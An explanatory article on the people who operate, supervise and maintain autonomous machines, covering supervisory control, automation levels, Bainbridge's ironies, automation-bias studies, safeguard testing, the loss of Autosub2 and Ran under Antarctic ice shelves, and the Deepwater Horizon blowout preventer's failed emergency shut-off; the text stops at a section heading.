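# Who maintains and supervises autonomous systems in deep-sea, space and hazardous-drug work

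## Operators, supervisors and maintainers of autonomous machines

An autonomous machine carries out a task for a time without a person steering it. Autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), which are untethered robots, survey the seabed without a pilot. Rovers drive across Mars between batches of instructions from Earth, and robots in hospital pharmacies measure out hazardous drugs, which can harm the people who handle them and include many cancer treatments. Much of the reason for automating this work is that people would be at risk in these places or could not be there at all. People still plan the tasks, watch what they can of the results and repair the equipment. They mostly do so from a distance, before or after the machine acts, and their work is easy to overlook.

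The word "autonomous" covers two kinds of technology. In conventional automation, such as an aircraft's autopilot, the machine follows rules written by engineers. In machine learning, which includes the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots, a program derives its behaviour from data. The classic research on people and automation deals with conventional systems such as chemical plants and aircraft, and researchers have only recently added experiments with machine learning.

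People still do mostly three jobs with autonomous machines. The operator gives the machine its tasks and commands. The supervisor checks its plans, actions or output and may stop or correct them. The maintainer inspects, tests, cleans, repairs or updates the machine and its safeguards. One technician on a small research ship may do all three jobs, while a large operation may divide them among several companies.

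Automation changes how much operators, supervisors and maintainers can each affect a mission. Ho, Pavlovic and colleagues (2011) point out in *Human Factors Issues When Operating Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, that an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) spares its crew the difficult work of piloting. But wireless signals travel poorly under water, so the crew often doesn't know where the vehicle is or whether it is working properly. Any basic telemetry usually arrives tens of seconds late and may be wrong. A supervisor on the ship therefore has little to supervise during the mission. The outcome depends far more on the work done before launch by the operator who wrote the plan and the maintainer who prepared the vehicle.

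### Supervisory control

Under supervisory control, a person sets goals and monitors while a computer carries out the detailed control. The idea grew out of the problem of signal delay. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so a person on Earth moving a mechanical arm there sees each movement late. People cope by moving the arm a little, stopping, and waiting for the picture to catch up. William Ferrell, who studied this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found that the time a job took rose in proportion to the number of waits. The work was possible but slow, and the delay hindered precise tasks the most.

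Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, proposed a way to work around the communication delay when controlling manipulators on the Moon and beyond. They wanted a computer-controlled unit at the far end, "capable of making limited decisions of its own but supervised from home base". The remote unit runs the fast control loop (touch something, feel resistance, stop) entirely on site. The slow loop carries only goals and progress reports between the unit and its supervisor, for which a delay of a few seconds matters much less.

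Thomas Sheridan then applied the idea to undersea work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) covers remotely controlled machines that do a diver's work. Divers were reaching the limit of how deep they could work, and many undersea jobs differ each time, so a machine that repeats one fixed routine could not do them. Nobody at the time knew how to build a robot that could manage such jobs alone.

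Brooks and Sheridan (1979), in *Superman*, described an example from the same laboratory, a manipulator that an operator could program on the spot. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guides the mechanical hand to the nut, records the position, and enters a short sequence: grip, turn half a circle, pull. If the arm meets more than a set force as it pulls, the nut is still on the bolt, and the program goes back for another half turn. Otherwise it stops and returns control. The operator chooses the nut, the force threshold and when to start, and can take over at any time by pulling on the control stick, but never commands an individual turn. Brooks and Sheridan found that supervisory control helped even with no delay, but that it had no advantage over an arm that copied the operator's hand movements directly and fed back the forces it met.

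In a later text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), Sheridan summarizes the supervisor's work as planning, programming the computer, monitoring, diagnosing problems and intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. By the definitions above, planning and programming are the operator's work and the rest is the supervisor's. The list omits maintenance, which somebody has to do in every system of this kind.

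### Levels of automation, and the loop

Sheridan and Verplank also left behind a scale that engineers still use. It has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that does the whole job on its own authority. The middle of the scale is where most of the arguments about human control take place. In the slightly reworded version that SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety, reproduces, three neighbouring levels run as follows:

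- Level 5: the computer carries out its recommendation when and if the human approves.
- Level 6: the computer allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts automatically.
- Level 7: the computer chooses a method, acts, and necessarily informs the human.

Levels 5, 6 and 7 differ in what happens when the person does nothing. At level 5 the machine waits, at level 6 it goes ahead, and at level 7 it has already acted.

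Level 5 puts a human in the loop, meaning the machine cannot take a given action until a person approves it. At level 6 the human is on the loop, so the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Level 7 counts as on the loop only if the person learns of the action early enough to change its course. The labels apply to single actions, so a machine can need approval for its route but not for its steering. They also depend on a working link. An operator may approve an AUV's entire mission plan and then be unable to intervene while the vehicle is out of contact.

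According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later textbook, Sheridan and Verplank wanted the scale to counter the popular belief that a system is either automated or not. They did not mean it as guidance for designers, though some critics have judged it that way. A more basic objection is that a one-dimensional scale treats any gain for the computer as a loss for the person. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) instead puts automation and human control on separate axes, with high levels of both as the goal. The nut program fits this view fairly well, since the arm did more by itself and the operator still had a stop button within reach. The ten levels remain useful for describing who must act before something happens, but they don't show whether that person has the information, time or skill to act well.

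### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) identified skill as the source of the trouble. She wrote about conventional automation in process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that a designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much of their work as possible, which leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate, often with little support for doing them. Their two main duties are then to monitor the machine and to take over when it fails.

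Operators need practice to take over from an automated system, because physical skills, especially timing, fade without use. An operator who used to run a process smoothly but has spent years watching a computer run it may overcorrect and make the process oscillate around its target. It is then hard for the operator to tell whether the fault or their own handling is causing the oscillation. Since something has usually already gone wrong when operators step in, they need more skill than average at a time when lack of practice has left them with less.

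Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time.

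Studies of vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm itself has stopped working. Operators who are required to keep a written log may still miss the failure, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that no person can check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the owners installed it to decide faster and on more information than a person can. The person monitoring it can judge at most whether the results look acceptable.

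All of this can go unnoticed in an automated plant's early years, because its first supervisors used to run it by hand and so have experience that their successors lack. This leads to Bainbridge's last irony, that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may require the greatest spending on training. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the resulting jobs as combining "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

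The main reply to Bainbridge is that the problem she identified is real, but better displays, training and task design can reduce it to a tolerable size. She proposed much of this herself. Displays can show target values next to actual ones. Operators can run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Automatic systems should fail obviously and not mask a growing fault by compensating for it. If stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down.

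This reply works best for faults that somebody has foreseen. Bainbridge conceded that instructors cannot simulate an unknown fault, and a display that is ideal for normal running may hide the start of something abnormal. Some of the remedies are also hard to apply on the seabed and in space. Nobody on Earth can steer a Mars rover by hand for ten minutes a shift, and an AUV beneath an ice sheet cannot easily stop. Strauch (2017), a retired accident investigator, concluded in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* that the problems persist. He cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better while controlling a system by hand than while monitoring an automatic one. His other main evidence is accidents, which prove that the problem still exists but leave out the times when a well-trained operator caught the fault and no accident followed.

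*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's method to the remedies of training, procedures and design. These usually aim to make human behaviour less variable, yet few of them would work if people did not adapt them to circumstances their designers had missed. Bainbridge made a similar point about plants that train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. This does not refute the reply, but it does mean that a new display or a thicker manual cannot replace a person who understands the machine.

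### Automation bias

Bainbridge's operator fails for lack of practice, but a supervisor whose skills are intact can also fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without adequate checking. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Errors of omission are harder to study and probably matter more where people rely on alarms to detect problems. *When Silence Signals Safety* (2026), an editorial about machine-learning systems that screen prescriptions, describes how people can come to treat the absence of an alert as confirmation that the order is correct.

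*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, measured how wrong advice affects trained professionals. Researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Assessors who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the reasoning. The physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for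 the leading diagnosis alone. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The 14-point gap reflects more than automation bias, because the trial had no group that worked without AI. Bad advice misled some physicians, which is automation bias, but the same physicians also went without the good advice that the others received. The cases were also fictitious, and the AI erred in half of them, a much worse record than a hospital would knowingly accept.

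Other study designs come closer to isolating the bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a machine-learning system's estimates. The system's advice improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone followed a wrong suggestion. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

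A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues found far bigger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and less sharply, from 82.3% to 45.5%, among very experienced readers.

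*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the effect and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, while experts on realistic tasks showed much weaker effects or none. Lack of incentive could therefore explain a good part of the bias, but not all of it, because the pathologists and radiologists were professionals doing something close to their daily work. Effort does seem to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work.

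Distrust also has drawbacks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the public (3.9% against 9.0%), but were no more likely to accept correct advice. AUV crews are a more extreme case, since Ho and colleagues report that trust in the vehicles is commonly low. Operators who have lost contact with a robot for hours do not easily become complacent about it. Complacency is more of a danger with machines that report constantly and are nearly always right, and with safeguards that never report anything.

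### Why untested safeguards decay

A last-resort safeguard is a device or routine meant to act when every other protection has failed. Examples include the emergency shut-off on the oil well that the rig Deepwater Horizon was drilling, and the devices meant to keep a large antenna, such as the one damaged at Goldstone in California, from turning too far. Such equipment is idle nearly all the time, while its batteries run down and its seals stiffen. Neither the operator nor the supervisor sees this happen, because a failed safeguard looks the same as a working one until it is needed. Only a maintainer can find the fault, by running a functional test that makes the safeguard do its job. An inspection or a paper check may miss the fault.

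Simple arithmetic shows how much the interval between tests matters. Suppose that a safeguard fails at a constant rate *r* per year, that nobody notices until the next test, and that each test finds any failure and leads to an immediate repair. The chance that the safeguard is dead *t* years after a test is then 1 − e^(−rt). An emergency can come at any moment, so the relevant figure is the average of that chance over the whole interval of *T* years:

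average chance of being dead = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

For short intervals this is close to rT/2, so halving the interval roughly halves the risk. In the table, *r* is 0.05 a year, an illustrative value not measured on any device.

| Years between tests | Average chance that the safeguard is dead | Chance just before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 5 | 12% | 22% |
| 10 | 21% | 39% |
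| 20 | 37% | 63% |

The device is equally well made in every row, and only the maintainer's schedule differs.

Engineers often fit two safeguards in case one fails, but the second does not make up for missing tests. If two such devices fail independently and both are tested yearly, the average chance that both are dead is below 0.1%. Over 20 years without tests, it is about 17%. Multiplying the 37% average for one device by itself gives only 14%, which is too low because both devices are most likely to have failed in the same late years. A shared cause, such as a bad batch of batteries, would raise the chance further.

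Real equipment departs from these assumptions, often for the worse. Old parts tend to fail faster than new ones. A test may also check only part of the device, such as the electronics but not the valve they are supposed to close, so faults in the valve keep accumulating undetected. Testing also interrupts work, and it can wear out the part or trigger the shutdown being tested. On the seabed or in space, a maintainer may be unable to reach the device.

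## Submarine robots lost under Antarctic ice

An ice shelf is the floating edge of a glacier, often hundreds of metres thick. Oceanographers want to measure the water beneath it because warm currents there melt the ice from below, but ships and divers can't reach it. A few research institutes therefore send autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), which travel alone under the ice for most of a day and return with their data. The vehicles rely mainly on conventional automation, following a list of waypoints and preset rules for emergencies. Two of them, Autosub2 in 2005 and Ran in 2024, did not return.

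### One mission from plan to recovery

In January 2009 Autosub3, a 6.7-metre vehicle belonging to the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton, England, made its first run beneath Pine Island Glacier in West Antarctica. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) describes how responsibilities were divided. Adrian Jenkins of the British Antarctic Survey, the lead scientist, listed the missions he wanted and how far each would go under the ice. The centre's engineers estimated the chance of losing the vehicle, and its director decided how much risk to accept. The team planned the route from radar measurements of the ice and soundings of the seabed in front of the glacier, and assumed that the seabed farther in was fairly flat.

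Maintainers prepare the vehicle on the ship. They fit its sensors, replace its batteries and ballast it, which means adding or removing weight until it is heavy enough to dive but still just floats. They also test the moving parts. During trials in Norway in 2007, a pre-dive check showed that the motor unit turning Autosub3's rudder was weak, so the team fitted one of a new design. The new unit overheated and seized, and the vehicle spent most of the mission circling at depth. The unit's current limit had been set to 3 amps instead of 0.3, which may have caused some of the damage, and tape over the wiring kept the heat in.

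*Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007) reports that accidents during launch and recovery have destroyed vehicles, and that some insurers have suggested that owners share the risk. At Pine Island, the team first ran Autosub3 on a two-hour test, then retrieved and checked the data. This was the supervisors' last good chance to call off the mission. The vehicle then went under the ice, staying 200 metres above the seabed, turned round 30 kilometres in and came back out. The trip took about 18 hours and covered 101 kilometres.

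Nobody could intervene during the 60 kilometres under the ice, because signals travel poorly under water and the ship has to stay outside the ice shelf. A better link would solve only part of the problem. In open water, an operator who hears of a fault can order the vehicle to the surface, where it can report its position and wait for the ship, but under an ice shelf the ice would block its way.

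Onboard fault-protection routines therefore handle emergencies, detecting faults and putting the vehicle into a safe state without waiting for people. International Submarine Engineering, which builds AUVs, describes its version in Marine Technology News' *Exploring Under The ice (& Keeping your AUV in one piece)*. The vehicle uses parameters that people set before launch to decide whether to abandon the mission and which way out is safest.

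If all goes well, the vehicle reaches a rendezvous point in open water and the crew lift it aboard. Engineers then check its records for faults before they let it dive again.

### Autosub2 under the Fimbul ice shelf

Autosub2, an earlier vehicle from the same centre, disappeared on 16 February 2005. Griffiths and Trembanis place the loss beneath 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres in from the seaward edge of the Fimbul ice shelf. It had completed its first successful mission under an ice shelf earlier in the same campaign.

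A board of inquiry concluded that a technical failure on the vehicle had caused the loss (Strutt, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, 2006). It could not identify the failure because nobody could recover the wreck, but it judged a loss of power and an abort command equally likely explanations. An abort is a last-resort safeguard that would probably have saved the vehicle in open water, but may have trapped it under 250 metres of ice.

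The board also estimated at what stage the fault had entered the vehicle. It gave a probability of 52% to manufacture and assembly, 25% to maintenance, 14% to design, 7% to operations and 1% to external causes. The first two together account for about three-quarters of the probability, and operations for very little. These percentages are the agreed opinion of a group of experts, and they do not establish that any particular person made a mistake.

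The board was most worried about electrical connectors and wiring, because the vehicle had so many connections and places where water could leak in. According to the National Oceanography Centre's history of the Autosub programme, badly designed commercial connectors had already caused severe trouble on a cruise in 2003, after which engineers did a major rebuild of Autosub2. The board asked for strict quality assurance during assembly. Testing a finished vehicle on deck gives weaker protection, since a connector that works in air can still leak under several hundred metres of water.

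The centre kept fault records, and Griffiths had published a statistical analysis of Autosub2's reliability in 2003. Brito and Griffiths attributed 11 of the 50 faults in the vehicle's record (22%) to human error. The true share could be higher, because a badly made joint may be logged as an electrical fault. The board accepted that the engineers followed sound practice, but they had no formal procedure for assessing reliability or risk when they made design decisions, which the board called a major management weakness. Its main recommendations included a strategy for managing risk and an analysis of reliability before every future campaign.

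### Ran under the Dotson ice shelf

Ran belonged to the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It was a version of the HUGIN, a commercial AUV made by the Norwegian company Kongsberg, and had a good record under the Dotson ice shelf before it vanished there. In 2022 it spent 27 days surveying the underside of the shelf and travelled more than 1,000 kilometres, according to the university's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*.

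The scientists returned in early 2024 on the South Korean icebreaker Araon to repeat the survey. According to *Submersible meets unhappy end after discovering "surprising" sand dune shaped base*, they had completed one repeat dive under Dotson when Ran failed to appear at its rendezvous point. The Araon broke off its voyage home, and the team searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones but found nothing. The university dates the loss to January, while ITGC, an international research programme on the nearby Thwaites Glacier, dates it to the first weekend of February.

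Nobody knows what happened to the vehicle. Anna Wåhlin, the oceanographer who led the project, told the University of Gothenburg that she suspected it had run into trouble and that something had then stopped it getting out. She also said that the ship had done nothing wrong. Her suspicion is consistent with a collision, a navigation error, an electrical failure or several other faults, and there is no way to tell which without the vehicle.

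*Analysis of causation of loss of communication with marine autonomous systems* warns that when a vehicle stops communicating, users may accept the first explanation they consider. If that explanation is wrong, the real cause remains in place for the next vehicle. The paper draws on two detailed investigations and failure data from 205 deployments of undersea gliders.

The university has used a donation and insurance money to order a replacement, Ran II, from Kongsberg, and expects delivery in the winter of 2026/27. According to the announcement on the German science news service idw, Ran II will have better navigation and more robust decision support in emergencies. Both are sensible for a vehicle that works under ice, though neither would have saved Ran if a leaking connector cut off its power.

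### Estimating the chance of a loss

If a vehicle has a 3% chance of being lost on each mission, and the missions are independent, it has about a 26% chance of being lost within ten missions (1 − 0.97¹⁰). The risk per mission is hard to estimate, because few AUVs have gone under an ice shelf and even fewer have vanished there, so nobody can work it out just by counting losses.

After Autosub2 was lost, Gwyn Griffiths, Mario Brito and colleagues developed a way to estimate the risk of loss from faults, which are common. They listed 67 faults that Autosub3 had suffered between 2005 and 2008. Specialists who had never worked for the centre judged 63 of them, and the centre's own experts judged the other four. For each fault, the experts estimated the chance of losing the vehicle if it occurred in open water, near the coast, under sea ice or under an ice shelf. Their estimates fell into an optimistic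 and a pessimistic group, which the analysts averaged separately. For a loose line that had wrapped around the propulsion motor, the optimists put the chance of loss under an ice shelf at 98% and the pessimists put it at 83%.

The next step turns these judgements into a curve of survival against distance. The analysts adapted the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to follow the survival of patients:

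S(r) = (1 − p₁/n₁) × (1 − p₂/n₂) × …

S(r) is the chance of surviving to distance r, and each bracket represents one fault that occurred before that distance. The experts supply p, the chance that the fault would have caused a loss. In the standard estimator, n is the number of runs that got at least as far as the point where the fault occurred. If p is 0.8 and n is 20, the fault lowers the estimated survival by 4%.

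For Autosub3 under an ice shelf, the optimistic curve fell by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 kilometres and by only 2 points in the next 70. Because most of the danger came early, the analysts proposed a monitoring distance. The vehicle would first run for tens of kilometres in water where the ship could recover it, and would go under the ice only if nothing broke.

In *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (2008), Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis applied this to four plans for Pine Island. The table combines their results with the initial estimates that Brito and Griffiths published.

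| Plan | Loss risk the director accepted | First estimate, optimists | First estimate, pessimists | Monitoring distance required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum set of missions, no sea ice | 10% | 26% | 56% | 28 km |
| Minimum set, sea ice in front of the glacier | 17% | 40% | 81% | 33 km |
| Desired set, no sea ice | 20% | 53% | 86% | 43 km |
| Desired set, sea ice in front of the glacier | 23% | 64% | 96% | 48 km |

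Every first estimate was far above what the director would accept. The team redesigned a part that had failed in 2006, removed that cruise mission's faults from the calculation and added the monitoring distance. The final estimates exactly matched the director's limits of 10%, 17%, 20% and 23%, which suggests that the analysts lengthened the monitored run until each estimate reached its limit. That is a legitimate way to design a precaution, but the final estimates are not independent evidence that the plan was safe.

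The team found no sea ice at Pine Island in 2009, and the first three missions under the glacier went well. On the fourth, Autosub3's collision avoidance failed and it hit the ice 55 kilometres in. Its emergency routine ended the mission, and the damaged vehicle navigated back to the rendezvous point on its own. It had also detected a ridge about 300 metres high on a seabed that the planners had assumed was fairly flat. Jenkins wanted two more missions to study the ridge.

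Three of the centre's own experts judged that the collision had carried a 58% chance of loss. Adding that estimate to the model put the risk at about 5% for each new mission, or 9% for the pair. The director approved both missions, and Autosub3 completed them after a test run. It had covered 510 kilometres under the ice in all.

The 9% figure may be too low. Brito and Griffiths fitted a smooth curve to the updated record, in which the chance of surviving x kilometres is S(x) = exp[−(x/3055)^0.5716]. For a vehicle that has already survived 48 kilometres, the chance of reaching 100 is S(100)/S(48), or 95%, which matches their 5% risk. But each new mission involved about 100 kilometres under the ice, and the 2008 plan put the monitored run before that. If the 48 kilometres are in addition to those 100, the right ratio is S(148)/S(48), and the risk is about 8% for each mission and 15% for the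 pair.

### How far to trust the experts

The method depends entirely on experts' opinions about faults, and those opinions varied widely. Averaged over all the faults, one expert put the chance of loss under an ice shelf at 7% and another at 39%. For a network failure that later tests traced to badly crimped wiring, the pessimists estimated an 84% chance of causing a loss under an ice shelf, while the optimists put it no higher than 41%. Only two of the eight experts in the published results were optimists about ice shelves, so if one of them had changed their mind, the optimistic estimate could have changed considerably.

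Griffiths and Trembanis cite evidence that technical expertise does not make a person's probability estimates less biased, so choosing better engineers would not necessarily help. Feedback on real outcomes may help, so owners have a reason to publish their faults and losses. Griffiths and Trembanis could collect only a few outcomes, and these were hard to apply to Autosub3. They believed, from what the manufacturer Hydroid told them, that none of its roughly 150 vehicles had been permanently lost. Eight of the first ten Seagliders, a slower type of underwater robot, had disappeared.

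Autosub3 returned safely from six missions under the ice. Brito and Griffiths credit years of improvement in the vehicle and in how people operated it. They may be right, but luck is hard to rule out after six missions. A vehicle with a 5% risk of loss on each mission would survive all six 74% of the time, and one with a 15% risk would still do so 38% of the time.

The method still improves on earlier ones. Griffiths had previously made such judgements alone while working closely with the Autosub team, and critics objected. The Autosub2 inquiry asked its experts to agree on a single answer, which can lead a group to settle on a shared mistake. Keeping the experts apart preserves their disagreement for others to see, and an owner who must state an acceptable risk in advance cannot easily claim afterwards that there was none. The ranking of faults also seems more reliable than the probabilities.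 Three faults appeared in both the optimists' and the pessimists' lists of the five most dangerous under an ice shelf, so maintainers could reasonably start with those.

### Modelling the crew and the vehicle together

Fault logs list what broke, but they seldom record whether the crew were tired or new to the job. Thieme and Utne, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), tried to include such factors in *A risk model for autonomous marine systems and operation*. They built a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities.

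To illustrate a single arrow with invented numbers, suppose a rested crew performs adequately on 95% of missions and a tired crew on 80%. If the crew is tired on a third of missions, crews perform adequately on 90% of missions overall. Halving the share of missions with tired crews raises that to 92.5%. The real network has many such arrows, linking training, experience, fatigue, workload, procedures, trust in the vehicle and several other factors to how well the operators perform. The network then combines operator performance with the vehicle's own abilities into one measure of how well people and machine work together.

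Thieme and Utne filled in the network for NTNU's own underwater robotics laboratory and found that the most helpful changes would be better-trained, more experienced operators and a vehicle with more reliable autonomous functions that can better assess its own situation. The training covers programming, maintenance, launch and recovery as well as watching a screen, so the result also applies to under-ice work. Other parts of the network, such as reaction time and communication delays, apply less well because they matter when an operator can change the plan during a mission, which is impossible under an ice shelf.

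The network has the same weakness as the Autosub method. Too few organisations have published investigations of lost AUVs to supply the probabilities, so Thieme and Utne relied on earlier research and on judgements of how strongly each factor acts. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so where two factors affect each other, as workload and fatigue might, the modeller has to pick one direction. The two recommendations are plausible, but nobody has yet tested them against records of real missions.

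### Repairs, rehearsals and the support ship

The centre's more recent experience is consistent with the inquiry's concern about the vehicle's condition before it dives. In *How to Make Underwater Exploration with Autonomous Vehicles More Reliable* (2024), Achille Martin, an engineer at the centre, reports that Autosub 5 was damaged during a deployment in January 2023. It failed to dive but kept trying, and could not receive messages over Wi-Fi. On a second attempt, its nose pointed up at about 60 degrees. The scientists cancelled the expedition without collecting any data, and other expeditions planned for the area were also cancelled.

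Engineers rebuilt and reballasted the vehicle and returned it to service by July. They also rehearsed its missions in a simulator. For some tests, they kept the real vehicle in a hangar and connected its software to a virtual ocean, so that staff could watch the rudders and thrusters respond. Martin estimates that the simulations saved two and a half days in a 22-day sea trial, which included 13 days of testing in the water. He also found that simulation helped most with software and least with electronics and mechanical parts, where the Autosub2 inquiry had suspected the fault. On a later deployment, Autosub 5 met its scientific goals, and then its batteries caught fire at a depth of 4,000 metres.

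Operators disagree about whether a ship should stay with an AUV while it works. Craig Wallace of the survey company Deep Sea Vision argued against it in 2025 on the website of Kongsberg, which makes the HUGIN AUV. Wallace says that he has left a HUGIN working alone for 55 hours, and that his crew once went ashore for a crew change while the vehicle kept working 160 kilometres off the coast. He thinks that following an AUV with a ship "defeats the point", because the ship could be sampling the seabed elsewhere and saving the client a separate cruise. He also praises the HUGIN's backup systems, which include a separate emergency battery. Wallace is a Kongsberg customer who worked for the company for 18 years, and he doesn't give a failure rate.

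Some underwater vehicles do operate independently. The National Oceanography Centre designed its Autosub Long Range to work without a research ship nearby and to send data by satellite when it surfaces. One of these vehicles spent five weeks travelling almost 2,000 kilometres from Plymouth to the edge of the continental shelf and back. Another mission went more than 40 kilometres under Dotson, the ice shelf where Ran later disappeared.

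The argument for a ship is strongest at the start of a dive. Autosub3's survival curve drops most steeply in the first 30 kilometres, and the trouble with Autosub 5 appeared while its crew were still close enough to retrieve it. A ship can also begin a search at once. When Autosub3 went missing in the Celtic Sea some years after Pine Island, its emergency beacon gave searchers an estimated position, and they recovered it. In open water, a reasonable compromise is to watch the vehicle for the first few hours and leave once it has run reliably. An uncrewed surface vessel might eventually do this more cheaply. Neither kind of vessel can follow an AUV under an ice shelf, and the Araon, which was there to meet Ran, could only search for it after it failed to appear.

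## The Deepwater Horizon's automatic emergency shut-off

Offshore oil wells also depend on machines on the seabed that nobody can reach quickly. A blowout preventer is a stack of heavy valves and clamps on top of a well. The rig's crew close it when oil or gas starts pushing up the well, to keep the oil or gas from reaching them. In April 2010 the rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing an exploratory well called Macondo in the Gulf of Mexico. Its preventer sat on the wellhead under about 1,500 metres of water. The crew lost control of the well on the evening of 20 April. Explosions killed 11 people, the rig sank two days later, and engineers did not plug the well permanently until September.

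The blowout preventer had an emergency routine that was supposed to seal the well without help from the rig. It ran a fixed sequence of valve commands when fixed conditions were met, and it used no AI. Most of what is known about why it failed comes from two investigations. Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian inspection company, carried out the first for the US government and reported it in *Forensic Examination of Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer* (2011). The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported the second in *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014).

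### How the shut-off was meant to work

The preventer could close the well in several ways. Its annular preventers were rubber rings that squeezed shut around the drillpipe, and its pipe rams closed around the pipe from both sides. As a last resort, it had a blind shear ram, a pair of blades designed to cut through the pipe and then seal the hole. The crew worked these with push buttons, which sent signals down armoured cables to two control pods on the preventer, labelled blue and yellow.

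The automatic routine, known as the deadman, worked the blades if the rig could no longer do so. The crew first had to arm it from a control panel. Each pod then watched for three conditions:

- it had lost electrical power and communication from the rig;
- it had lost contact with the other pod;
- it had lost hydraulic pressure from the rig.

If all three occurred together, the pods ran on their own batteries and opened valves that let stored high-pressure fluid drive the blades shut.

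Each pod contained two computers, and any of the four could complete the sequence alone. The valve that released fluid to the blades had two wire coils, one for each computer in the pod, and either coil could open it. Each computer had its own 9-volt battery to start the command, but the pod's two computers shared the 27-volt battery that powered the coils.

On 20 April the crew closed an annular preventer at about 9:43 pm, but it leaked. Four minutes later they closed a pipe ram, and the pressure readings suggest this stopped the flow. By then a large amount of gas had passed the preventer, and the first explosion came at 9:49. Someone on the bridge then pressed the emergency disconnect button, which should have cut the pipe and released the rig from the well. Nothing happened, most probably because the explosion had severed the cables, according to Det Norske Veritas. The same damage should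 have triggered the deadman.

### Two pods and their faults

The blue pod's 27-volt battery was too weak to open the valve. Engineers who traced the pod's circuits in 2011 found several wires missing, broken, disconnected or in the wrong place. The Chemical Safety Board believes the bad wiring made the pod register a loss of power and communication as soon as the crew armed the deadman. The pod then used its battery to keep checking for a loss of hydraulic pressure, and the battery ran flat before the accident.

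The evidence that the battery was flat is stronger than the evidence for what drained it. Transocean, which owned the rig, argued that the battery had run down after the pod fired successfully on 20 April. The Board rejected this, but nobody tested how or when the wires got into that state. Det Norske Veritas also found that the blue pod had undergone a factory acceptance test in June 2009, which the Board says such wiring could not have passed. If both are right, either the wires failed later or whoever ran the test did not follow the procedure.

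In the yellow pod, the valve that served the blades had two wires swapped, so its coils cancelled out each other's magnetic fields when both had power.

| Coils with power | Correctly wired valve | Yellow pod's valve |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Opens | Stays shut |
| One | Opens | Opens |
| Neither | Stays shut | Stays shut |

The deadman sends power to both coils, so the yellow pod should have failed too. But one of the pod's 9-volt batteries was failing. The Chemical Safety Board concludes that this battery was probably dead on 20 April, which left one coil idle and allowed the other to open the valve. The battery fault had offset the wiring fault, so a maintainer who fitted a fresh battery without checking the wiring would have disabled the pod.

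The Board's main evidence came from two sets of tests. During the examination after the accident, engineers ran the deadman three times on the yellow pod with its original valve, and it closed the blades each time. The first closure came late, as it would if the battery had died partway through the test. The Board also obtained a similar valve and miswired it in the same way. This valve stayed shut with both coils powered and opened when the testers cut the power to one.

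### Why routine tests missed the faults

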